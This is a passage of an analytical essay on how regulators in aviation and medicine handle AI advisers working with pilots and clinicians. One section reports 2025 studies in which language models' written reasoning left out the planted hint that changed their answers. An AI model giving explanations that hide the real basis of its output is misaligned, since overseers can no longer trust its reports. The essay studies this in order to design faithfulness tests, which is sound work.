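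The proposal does not permit certified systems to learn while in operation. A pilot's objection could therefore change the recommendation on one flight, but pilots would have to repeat it on later flights until the manufacturer issued an update. The restriction makes the system's behaviour easier to certify, though the repetition may frustrate pilots.

EASA (2026) then released a draft of Issue 3 for comment in June. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit base of knowledge. It also covers Level 3, advanced automation, where the operator may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on the opening chapters, shows that the draft keeps the distinction between cooperation and collaboration and the principle that operators need the right information in the right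 detail at the right moment. The term "human-AI teaming", which covered both cooperation and collaboration in Issue 2, now seems to refer only to collaboration.

The draft also introduces remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only after an alert. Someone who has not been following the flight has to work out what is happening from that alert, so the content and timing of explanations matter more at Level 3. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) acknowledged that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported the same month that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains, as developers demonstrated cockpit AI systems in Cologne.

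### Transparency, coactive design and argumentation

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of transparency for machines that work with people. They modelled the levels on the three parts of situation awareness. At level 1, the machine shows its current state, its goal and its proposed action. Level 2 adds the reasoning and the constraints behind the proposal. Level 3 adds the expected outcome and the uncertainty about it.

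For the electric aircraft, level 1 would be the battery warning and the proposed turn to Northfield. Level 2 would add that the machine prioritizes a reachable runway over a long one, and level 3 would add that the charge may run out a minute before the aircraft reaches Easton. Unlike the ten levels of automation, which describe authority, these levels describe information, so a machine with very little authority can still be highly transparent. The original model covers only what the machine shows the operator, but a later version added information from the operator to the machine.

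Coactive design starts from how the human and machine depend on each other. Johnson and colleagues developed it as an alternative to levels of autonomy, which they criticised for leaving out this dependence. The designer splits the work into small tasks and asks, for each one, who can do it, who could help, and what the partners would need from each other for the help to work. The answers become requirements for observability, predictability and directability. In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) define observability as visibility of the machine's progress and the human's actions, predictability as transparency about future intentions and activities, and directability as the human's ability to redirect the machine's resources, activities and priorities.

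Cleland-Huang and colleagues applied these ideas to drones for emergency response. They point out that a still picture goes out of date while a person analyses it, so displays have to update continuously and also show past actions. The machine requests human help when its confidence is low. They also warn that pilot and machine may carry out competing plans, as happened in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, where automation repeatedly pushed the nose down while pilots struggled to raise it. Those pilots needed a reliable way to redirect the machine as well as an explanation.

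A coactive analysis of the diversion would have revealed a problem with checking Northfield's runway. The pilot can hear radio calls that the machine does not process, and the machine can read data that the pilot has no time to open. Each therefore needs to see which source the other is using, and the pilot needs a quick way to enter information from the radio calls.

Neither design specifies how an objection should change the conclusion. Argumentation-based dialogue does, using a graph in which claims attack each other. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the standard formal treatment in 1995. Under its most cautious rule, the system accepts every claim that nothing attacks, rejects the claims that those attack, and repeats the process with whatever remains. The dispute over the diversion could contain five claims:

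| Claim | Source | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| N: Land at Northfield | Machine | E |
| E: Land at Easton | Pilot | N |
| B: A disabled aircraft is blocking Northfield's runway | Pilot | N |
| F: The charge may not last to Easton | Machine | E |
| C: Northfield's tower has just reported the runway clear | Tower | B |

With only N and E, the claims attack each other and the rule accepts neither. Adding B defeats N, so the rule accepts Easton. Adding F defeats E as well, so neither airport is acceptable and the pilot and machine should look for a third. Adding C defeats B, so N no longer has an undefeated attacker and the rule accepts Northfield.

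A graph like this helps a certifier because it records which claim decided the matter and lets engineers test in advance how the machine responds to each combination of claims. However, its basic form does not account for how strong a claim is. "The charge may not last" completely defeats Easton whether the chance of running out is 2% or 60%, although later versions allow claims to have different strengths. The result also depends on when the dialogue stops. If time had run out after the pilot mentioned the blocked runway but before the machine raised the charge, the rule would have picked Easton only because nobody had yet answered the last objection.

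### The diversion with two minutes and with ten seconds

If the pilot has two minutes to decide, the machine could announce: "Battery overheating. Ten to fourteen minutes' charge. Recommend Northfield, six minutes. Easton, eleven. Two minutes to decide. If no answer, continuing to Easton." This takes about nine seconds at 150 words a minute. If the pilot asks why Easton is not good enough, the machine replies that the battery might run out a minute before they arrive. By then, perhaps 25 seconds have passed.

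The pilot then objects that Northfield's runway is blocked. The machine repeats the claim, so the pilot can correct any speech recognition error, and reports that neither airport is now acceptable. It suggests calling Northfield's tower. While the pilot makes the call, the machine stays silent and shows a countdown. The tower replies after 40 seconds that the runway is clear. The machine renews its recommendation, and the pilot turns back with about half a minute to spare.

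If the pilot still refuses, the machine should help with the flight to Easton, for example by cutting unnecessary power use and looking for places to land on the way. It should reopen the argument only if something changes, such as a drop in the estimated charge, because repeating the same reason would distract the pilot without adding information.

Now suppose the warning comes 110 seconds later. Northfield is 7 minutes 50 seconds away, Easton is 9 minutes 10 seconds away, and the charge may last only 8 minutes 10 seconds. Northfield may be out of reach in ten seconds, and the full announcement would take nearly all of that time. A shorter one, such as "Turn back to Northfield. Charge may not reach Easton", takes about four seconds, which leaves the pilot six to understand it and act.

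| Exchange | With two minutes | With ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and reason | Full statement with estimates | One short message |
| Pilot asks why | Machine answers | Training has to supply the answer |
| Pilot objects | Natural speech, which the machine repeats back | One button for an objection that designers foresaw |
| Checking a disputed fact | Pilot calls the tower | Machine has to have checked already |
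| Finding a third option | Machine searches on request | Machine has to have one ready |
| Changing who does what | Pilot hands over a task | Crew procedures have to fix it beforehand |
| No answer | Visible countdown to a stated default | Default that the pilot knows from training |

In the dialogue that remains, the machine makes a proposal with one reason, and the operator answers yes, no or with a prepared objection. For a "runway blocked" button to be useful, designers must already have decided whether the pilot's report outweighs the machine's data and what the machine will propose next. These choices look like interface details, but they determine how authority is divided between the pilot and the machine.

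The short limit also changes what the machine should recommend. If the aircraft turns back at the deadline and the charge lasts 12 minutes, as the higher estimate predicts, Easton stays within reach for another 90 seconds. If the aircraft continues and the low estimate is right, it can reach neither airport. Turning back therefore protects against the worse case and gives the pilot time to argue about where to land. Designers could look in advance for similar moves that keep several options open. They will not always find one, because some actions, such as launching an air-defence missile, cannot be undone.

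Someone also has to choose what the aircraft does if the pilot doesn't respond. If it continues, the pilot keeps authority, but the aircraft may run out of charge because the pilot was confused for ten seconds. If it turns back, the machine has authority for that one action. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes this and, as Halldale reports, warns against rules that could be read as giving AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. That position is easier to defend when the pilot has two minutes to respond than when the pilot has ten seconds, because in ten seconds an overloaded pilot may not be making a decision at all.

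### Whether an explanation gives the real reason

All of these designs depend on the machine giving the reason that produced the recommendation. Suppose a route planner chooses Northfield because of the charge, and a language model that writes the explanation adds that the wind is lighter there. A pilot who knows that the wind has just changed might reject a sound recommendation over something that played no part in it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process behind the output. Even if the wind at Northfield really is lighter, this explanation is unfaithful because the planner did not base its choice on the wind.

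Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested faithfulness in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a language model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and planted hints are unlike the data in a cockpit, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular aviation system. The results do show that fluent reasoning can leave out the factor that changed the answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported more encouraging results later that year. Written reasoning nearly always revealed the hint when it was too complicated for a model to use without reasoning at length.

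Operators usually ask for an explanation after the system has made its recommendation, which may make the explanation less reliable. In another 2025 study, Anthropic traced the calculations inside a model as it added two numbers. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, but the model's explanation described carrying the one, as taught in school. A pilot who asks "why Northfield?" could get a similarly plausible account of how people usually choose airports.

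Systems other than language models have the same problem. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) adds an explanation layer to a system that learned to give advice by trial and error, because controllers cannot see directly how such a system works. Someone would have to test these explanations against the system's behaviour before controllers relied on them. In objective EXP-17, EASA asks applicants to ensure that explanations are valid. It suggests no means of compliance for this objective, although it does for those on the content, detail and timing of explanations.

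One possible test is to change the stated reason and see whether the recommendation changes. If engineers raise the charge in a simulator until Easton is comfortably within reach, the machine should stop recommending Northfield. If they vary the wind over a wide range and the recommendation stays the same, the wind was probably not a reason. The test can mislead when two reasons are each sufficient. If Easton were also closed, extra charge would make no difference, even though the low charge was a real reason for avoiding it. Engineers would have to vary factors in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors.

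Designers can also restrict the language model to putting the planner's reasons into words. The planner could record the factors that decided its ranking, and a separate program could block any factor not in the record. For the ten-second message, a fixed template would be enough. The machine could not answer questions outside that record, but a pilot is better off with "no data" than with an invented reason. A language model that makes the recommendation itself has no comparable record, so the main check is to test it on changed inputs. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft of Issue 3 opens the way for such models only under strict limits on how critical their function may be.

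## Rules for civil aviation

European aviation law has separate rules for aircraft, crews and operators. Manufacturers must show that a design meets the certification specifications for its type of aircraft. Pilots earn their licences under the Aircrew Regulation, and airlines fly under the Air Operations Regulation, which requires them to identify and manage the risks of changes to their operations. EASA notes in Issue 2 that the Aircrew Regulation is not intended to certify products and does not address their design, so a machine doing a co-pilot's job would not take a check flight with the pilots it works with.

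In 2024 EASA expected the existing product rules to be adequate for machines that assist pilots or act under their direction. For machines that share authority with a pilot, it expected to need new guidance, revised rules on operating procedures and crews, and possibly changes to the certification specifications.

Some of EASA's objectives already cover both the product and the people who use it. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, should assess whether the machine will erode its users' skills and manage that risk through training. This addresses Bainbridge's worry about operators who lose practice, but a manufacturer does not run an airline's training, so someone else has to make sure the practice takes place.

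The unit of approval is broader in air traffic control than for airborne systems. The EU regulation on air traffic control defines a "functional system" as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment. An air traffic service provider that gives its controllers a new automated adviser must assess the safety of the change to the whole functional system. The standard definition of an airborne system covers only a set of items that together perform a function. European law therefore already provides for assessing people and machines together in the control room, but not in the cockpit.

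### EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI applications by how far the machine takes over decisions and actions. Issue 2 defines six levels, from 1A to 3B, and the agency's September 2026 paper includes a Level 0 below them.

| Level | What the machine does | Person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: information only | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Full | Software that sorts sensor data |
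| 1A: augmentation | Adds to the information a person sees | Full | A display that points out other aircraft |
| 1B: assistance | Helps a person choose between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically under the person's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B: collaboration | Shares the task and takes some decisions itself | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
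| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, while a person can step in after an alert | Limited | A fleet of drones with one supervisor |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | A drone flight that nobody monitors |

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other member's approval. By that definition, the pilot's "full" authority at Level 2A is questionable. In one of EASA's examples, the system decides at the decision height to continue the landing unless the pilot chooses to go around. The pilot can veto this decision, but the system does not need the pilot's approval to make it. A pilot who is watching closely and has time to object keeps control in practice. But the level does not take into account how much time the pilot has, so a pilot with one second to object could formally have "full" authority.

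The step to Level 2B separates authority from responsibility. EASA says that the end user remains accountable for the operation throughout Level 2, as in current practice. Yet in its example of a shared descent, the machine manages the speed while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim and doesn't interfere with the throttles. Because lowering the nose makes an aircraft speed up, investigators might struggle to say whether the pilot or the machine caused it to fly too fast, but the pilot would be accountable for both parts of the task.

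A system's level depends on the most it can do and doesn't change during a flight. A machine that advises for an entire flight but can take over in an emergency has the level of its emergency role from take-off. When in doubt, applicants should assume the higher level. This is a sensible way to decide how much evidence to require, but a crew can't use it to tell who has authority at a given moment. Issue 2 classifies only systems that contain machine learning, so conventional automation has no level, however much authority it has. This would include the software involved in the 737 MAX accidents.

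The evidence EASA requires also depends on how much damage a failure could do. For airborne equipment, assurance levels run from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, through D, for minor effects, to E, for none. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning at levels A or B, and it limits systems trained without labelled examples to level D. These restrictions exclude much of a human co-pilot's work. A virtual co-pilot could perhaps handle routine radio calls, but it would not be allowed to fly a final approach if an error there might cause a crash.

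### From guidance to binding rules

EASA's rulemaking task on AI has to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems reach aviation through aviation rules. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four subtasks. The first is a general framework, the second is guidance on how to comply with it, and the other two are changes to the rules for two groups of aviation domains. The terms list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, with separate entries for airworthiness, air operations, aircrew and air traffic controllers' licences.

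EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets out general standards for AI systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses when Ryan reported on the task on 10 September. A second proposal is meant to apply the framework to individual domains. AIN reported in 2025 that EASA would issue it in 2026, but EASA had not done so by the time of Ryan's report.

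The second proposal matters more for a machine that acts as a crew member. The first can set standards for an AI system and its interface, including the dialogue objectives, but the second is meant to adapt the rules that contain the split between aircraft, crew and operator. EASA could amend each of these rules carefully and still give nobody the task of judging the combination.

Meanwhile, the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. EASA (2026) released the draft of Issue 3 on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft introduces "delegated oversight" for Level 3, in which an independent system does the monitoring in place of a human. EASA intends this to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Delegated oversight would relieve people of a monitoring task that they do badly, but someone would have to show that the monitoring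 system does not fail in the same situations as the system it monitors.

The draft also gives some credit for "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally counted the harm a system could do by failing, but not the accidents it might prevent. Under the draft, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. An EASA board would decide each case. This credit adds the harm of not acting on good advice to the expected-loss comparison. But the benefit of advice depends on whether crews follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so a manufacturer could not establish a net benefit by testing the machine alone. The draft would also allow "shadow operations" to gather real-world data, but these would not establish it either if crews never acted on the machine's advice.

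### EASA's advice to other regulators

In September 2026 EASA presented its approach to the civil aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific. Its paper recommends that the evidence for a system be in proportion to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. Under its test for software tools that aviation organisations use, a tool may need no qualification of its own if someone verifies its outputs fully and independently, but it does need qualification if people rely on those outputs unchecked.

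The same reasoning could apply in a cockpit. A pilot with two minutes, a radio and a view of the runway can verify part of a diversion recommendation, but a pilot with ten seconds and only the machine's display cannot. In the second case, the manufacturer should have to provide stronger evidence that the recommendation is right. On this reasoning, a regulator should give little or no credit for a check that the crew would not have time to make.

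EASA does not consider a human "in the loop" sufficient, so according to the paper, the human role should be "clear and workable". Regulators should ask whether that role is realistic, how the applicant has dealt with alerts, explanations, override and training, and who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation.

Applicants should describe the human role before they discuss routes to approval, because it is expensive to discover after years of development that a system depends on pilots who never get distracted. However, EASA does not specify what counts as an acceptable answer to its questions about this role. To call a role "realistic", an authority would need to know, for instance, how many wrong recommendations crews catch in the time available and how many misses it would accept. EASA also asks about responsibility only for advanced automation, although its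 Level 2B already makes the pilot accountable for decisions that the machine can make.

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) contrasts this with EASA's preference for writing standards first. The FAA settles new questions in "issue papers", which record how a particular applicant will show that it meets the existing rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI favours starting with low-risk functions and with models that no longer learn in service. The roadmap warns against personifying AI and places accountability with designers and developers. EASA's statement about the end user concerns the operation, so the two positions are compatible. However, neither position establishes who is accountable if a competent pilot using a sound product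 makes a bad decision with it.

The main American example is a Collins Aerospace system that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a function at assurance level D, with a pilot deciding whether to follow each recommendation. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on how this evidence could show compliance. Engineers can presumably compare the network's output with that of the original algorithm. A system that recommends emergency diversions would be harder to test, because experienced pilots may disagree about the right answer.

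For trained models in general, the FAA wants evidence on six characteristics: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and completeness of the data. All six describe the model, so a system could do well on every one while pilots accept its rare bad recommendations without checking them.

The FAA's existing human-factors rule for large aeroplanes, section 25.1302, comes closer to testing the team. The manufacturer must show that trained, qualified crew members can safely perform the tasks that go with the equipment, including when they use it with other equipment. As far as practicable, the design must also let the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. EASA has an equivalent rule and considers it still valid for AI. Accepting bad advice from a usually reliable machine is a predictable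 error, so an authority could arguably use this rule to require trials in which the machine gives wrong recommendations. But the rule assumes a qualified crew, so it would not catch a later decline in skill or an airline that gives pilots less practice than the trial crews had.

European and American standards bodies are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. Its first release, planned for mid-2026, was to cover only assurance levels C and D. EASA worried that it would arrive too late for its rulemaking, while the FAA objected that it emphasised the development process over evaluation of the finished system. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, want regulators to agree on one process because duplicate certification would be expensive. Their companies would benefit, but safety is also an argument for a single process, since pilots fly the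 same aircraft types under both regulators.

### HUCAN and the sociotechnical system

In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe the European HUCAN research project's framework for designing air traffic systems with certification in mind. It assesses the sociotechnical system as a whole, meaning the machines together with the people, roles and procedures around them. The project concluded that certification must become continuous over a system's life and cover more than technical performance. Its ten areas of assessment include human factors, accountability, responsibility and liability as well as safety and security.

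The project's method has seven steps. Designers choose criteria for acceptable performance and describe the system, including each operator's tasks and responsibilities. They list what could vary in service, such as controllers' reaction times, different interpretations of the same message, sensor errors and extreme weather. They use this list to construct scenarios in which something important goes wrong. They then assess the scenarios, compare the results with the criteria and improve any assessment that is too uncertain. A scenario could combine a late alert, a busy controller and a plausible but wrong recommendation, each of which might be harmless on its own.

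The framework also tracks how ready a technology is for its users, separately from how well the technology works. A recommendation engine might be accurate enough for service while its interface has been through only a few trials with controllers. The project's toolbox contains 15 methods, including simulations with people in the loop, usability tests and an analysis of who would be liable in a given scenario. None covers how to assure the training of a machine learning model, for which the project refers to other work.

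HUCAN explains in some detail how to examine a team, but it is a method for designers. It does not create a certificate or give any authority the power to refuse one. Its areas can also conflict, since a design that adds approvals to make responsibility clearer may be slower. The framework reveals such conflicts, but somebody still has to decide how much delay is acceptable. Lanzi and colleagues say the framework still needs to be applied to multiple use cases.

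### Objections from pilots

The European Cockpit Association warns against giving AI systems even limited operational authority. This would rule out Level 2B, where the pilot has only partial authority. The effect on Level 2A is less clear, because EASA says pilots keep full authority there, but the association could reasonably disagree if it looked at what happens when a pilot does nothing.

Pilots' associations have also campaigned against flying with fewer pilots. In 2023 the European association joined the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations and the North American Air Line Pilots Association in a coalition on the issue. They argue that a second pilot catches errors, shares the work in an emergency and can take over if the other is incapacitated. A 2025 study for EASA supported part of this case. It examined flights on which one pilot would stay at the controls during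 the cruise while the other rested, and concluded that, with current cockpits, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots at work.

That finding does not settle whether a better cockpit could do the second pilot's job. The associations also have an interest in keeping pilots employed. Still, a regulator can test for the functions they identify. The manufacturer of a machine that replaces the second pilot should have to show that it detects when the first pilot has stopped responding and catches the kinds of mistake a colleague would catch.

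The wider profession also has concerns. In an EASA survey on the ethics of AI in aviation, 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one of the uses described, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Those respondents may have welcomed other uses, so the figure is a poor measure of overall support. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* reports that most respondents wanted robust regulation and supervision, and that participants worried about losing skills as AI took over tasks.

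### What has been certified

The best-documented regulatory result for machine learning in the cockpit is the agreement on the Collins adviser. The agreement settles how to show compliance but does not approve a particular installation. The adviser would count as Level 1B under EASA's scheme because it recommends an altitude and the pilot decides.

For early applications, EASA has used special conditions based on its guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, and CAPA mentioned a traffic-detection system that EASA might certify early in 2026. Neither EASA's September 2026 paper nor Ryan's report from the same month mentions a completed approval. A system that only detects and displays other aircraft would in any case be at Level 1A.

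Cockpit systems that help with decisions are at the demonstration stage. One of the ten finalists in a competition at EASA's September conference helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot remains the decision-maker. Issue 2 includes a "virtual use case", called Proxima, for a machine that works with a pilot as a team.

In 2020 the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland, which can take over a small aircraft and land it if the pilot is incapacitated. Autoland has more authority in an emergency than either the altitude adviser or the traffic detector, but it would have no AI level under Issue 2 because it runs on conventional software.

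## Rules for medicine

American rules for medical software treat machine learning and conventional programs alike. They depend largely on whether a clinician can check the software's advice. Software intended to help diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates and often must clear or approve before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 narrowed the definition of a device to exclude several kinds of software, including decision support that meets four criteria.

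### The four criteria

The agency's current reading of the criteria is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is non-binding guidance. In simplified form, exempt software:

1. does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitoring system
2. displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline
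3. supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional
4. is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device. Criteria 1 and 2 concern input data. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The FDA also treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen measurements as a pattern, but generally not vital signs taken at separate visits. A sepsis program that continuously reads a bedside monitor is therefore a device, even if it provides clear explanations for its output.

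Criterion 4 comes closest to requiring dialogue. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected patient data. A doctor could then see, for example, that a sepsis estimate had left out the patient's surgery the day before. But the criterion does not require the software to accept that information from the doctor and revise its estimate.

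The criterion also depends on what the manufacturer intends. Software that meets all four criteria does not go through FDA review before sale, so the manufacturer is the first to judge whether clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption relies on clinicians' review as a safeguard, but developers may need usability tests "in some cases", so the software may be sold without anyone having tested it with clinicians. In the FDA's examples of exempt software, the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training", but a doctor with forty patients may not have that time, even for a decision that is not medically urgent.

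### Urgency in the 2022 and 2026 guidance

The FDA's 2022 guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, excluded software for time-critical decisions under two criteria. Under criterion 3, the agency held that such software directs a clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. It cited automation bias, since people who must act urgently have too little time to consider other information. Under criterion 4, it held that a clinician was unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. Fulmer and Paulsen (2022) confirmed both readings in *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, a set of FDA webinar slides.

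Criterion 3 also excluded software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list, because people are more likely to accept a single answer without looking further. Even a risk score for a particular disease counted as a specific output.

King & Spalding objected in *FDA’s Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022) that the agency had added conditions to criterion 3 that are "found nowhere" in the statute. The objection has some merit, because an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation. It has less force against criterion 4, because lack of time directly affects whether a clinician can review anything.

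On 6 January 2026 the FDA reissued the guidance, moving its discussion of time pressure and automation bias from criterion 3 to criterion 4 and dropping the passage on risk scores. Software that gives a single specific output still fails criterion 3 and is therefore legally a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, the FDA said it would exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

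Lawyers disagreed about how much this changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concluded that the FDA had expanded how clinicians could use non-device software. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* concluded that software for time-critical decisions remained a regulated device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) found that the FDA had spread its analysis of urgency across criteria 3 and 4. An article in the National Law Review noted that one reference to time-critical decisions remained under criterion 3, perhaps by mistake.

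The FDA removed that leftover reference in a further version on 29 January. But the most important statement for urgent software is under criterion 4, where the FDA has said since 2022 that it does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the criterion. A later paragraph makes urgency something the agency "considers", which might suggest a case-by-case judgement. The examples support the stricter reading, because the FDA lists every function it describes as time-critical as a device. JD Supra is therefore right that criterion 3 is now easier to meet, and Arnall Golden Gregory is right about the outcome for urgent software.

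The larger change is for software that makes a single recommendation for a non-urgent decision. The FDA can now exercise enforcement discretion for a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke, but not for one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. It sets no general time limit to separate the two. It classes a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, without specifying how far ahead the prediction extends. The National Law Review also notes that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

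The move to criterion 4 could still matter for urgent software, because the guidance allows manufacturers to use other approaches that enable independent review. A manufacturer could try to show that doctors can review the basis of the software's recommendation within, say, a minute. In 2022 that evidence would not have helped, because urgency alone was enough to fail criterion 3. Now it would at least address the FDA's stated reason, though the guidance gives no example in which such an argument succeeds.

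### One sepsis recommendation under both versions

Suppose the ward's software uses occasional vital signs and laboratory results from the patient's record, and therefore meets criteria 1 and 2. It displays "High risk of sepsis. Start antibiotics now."

Under the 2022 guidance, this software fails criterion 3 because it gives a specific diagnostic output, names a treatment and supports an urgent decision. It also fails criterion 4 because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. Under the 2026 guidance, the urgency no longer counts under criterion 3, but the specific output does, and the software still fails criterion 4. It therefore doesn't qualify for enforcement discretion, even if antibiotics are the only appropriate treatment. The FDA lists a sepsis alarm as a device in both versions, citing only criterion 3 in 2022 and criteria 3 and 4 in 2026.

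Small changes to the product make more difference than the change in guidance. The table applies both versions of the guidance to several variants of the product, all of which use only data from the record.

| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm that recommends antibiotics at once | Device: fails 3 and 4 | Device: fails 3 and 4 |
| Ranked list of urgent treatments, after a doctor has diagnosed sepsis | Device: fails 3 and 4 | Device: fails 4 |
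| One named antibiotic to consider, not urgent | Device: fails 3 | Enforcement discretion, if it is the only appropriate option and the doctor can review the basis |
| Ranked list of antibiotics, not urgent | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis |

A manufacturer probably could not change the alarm's regulatory status by deleting the word "now" and presenting the alarm as something to consider, since the FDA describes sepsis as life-threatening and treats an alert for it as supporting an urgent decision. The boundary is less clear for software that suggests an antibiotic for an infection that could turn into sepsis overnight.

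The FDA keeps software under review when a clinician has little chance to check its output. But the device rules apply to the manufacturer, and the hospital also affects how quickly a ward responds to an alarm and how often the alarm is correct on that ward.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software can take the software out of device regulation. In the European Union, human oversight is something that a high-risk AI system must allow before it can go on sale. Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

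- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Human oversight measures under the EU AI Act must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The manufacturer can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act therefore makes both the manufacturer and the hospital responsible for human oversight, which the American exemption does not.

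A stop button adds little to the sepsis alert, because the alert does nothing until a doctor acts on it. It matters more that doctors interpret the alert correctly and avoid automation bias, but Article 14 does not set a minimum time for the doctor to decide or a share of wrong recommendations that doctors must catch. A manufacturer might try to address automation bias with an on-screen warning, and experiments would be needed to show whether it changed what doctors did. The article also does not require the system to take account of a doctor's objection, so the software may go on repeating an estimate that the doctor has overridden.

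Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. National authorities designate these assessors, which are called "notified bodies". Their assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. The law firm Osborne Clarke calls this a "dual compliance pathway" because manufacturers must satisfy both the AI Act and the regulations on medical devices or in vitro diagnostics.

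The medical device industry wanted an arrangement closer to aviation's, where the AI Act's requirements apply through aviation rules. According to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to move medical devices into the part of the Act that works this way. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the final compromise on the Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, left out the change. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, complained that industrial AI had won an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical devices had not. Its members would save money under a single set of rules. Whether patients would have lost protection depends on how much of Article 14 the device rules would have kept.

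The Omnibus also postponed the duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and access to essential services
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that fall under the safety laws listed in Section A of Annex I, which include the medical device regulations.

The later date, August 2028, will therefore apply to most medical devices, but IPN warns that some may also fall under Annex III. Software for triage in an emergency department is a likely candidate because Annex III lists emergency patient triage, so its manufacturer would be unwise to count on the extra eight months. An alert for patients already on a ward looks more like an ordinary device, to which the later date would apply.

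Even then, systems already on the market will generally come under the Act's new duties, including Article 14, only after a significant change to their design. In 2029, a hospital could still be using a sepsis alert that never had to meet Article 14.

### Regulators, boards, hospitals and states

Medical device regulators assess products. In the United States, state medical boards license and discipline doctors, and state law determines what counts as practising medicine. Hospitals decide what work each doctor may do, which software to buy, where to set the threshold for an alert and who responds to alerts at night.

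None of these bodies is responsible for determining whether a doctor and a sepsis alert make good decisions together. The medical board may have licensed the doctor twenty years before the hospital installed the alert. The FDA can examine the manufacturer's evidence, but it does not set the number of patients per doctor on a night shift. The hospital can best observe the two together, but it also pays for the software and the staff, so it is judging its own arrangements. The FDA does not review exempt software, which makes the hospital's role more important.

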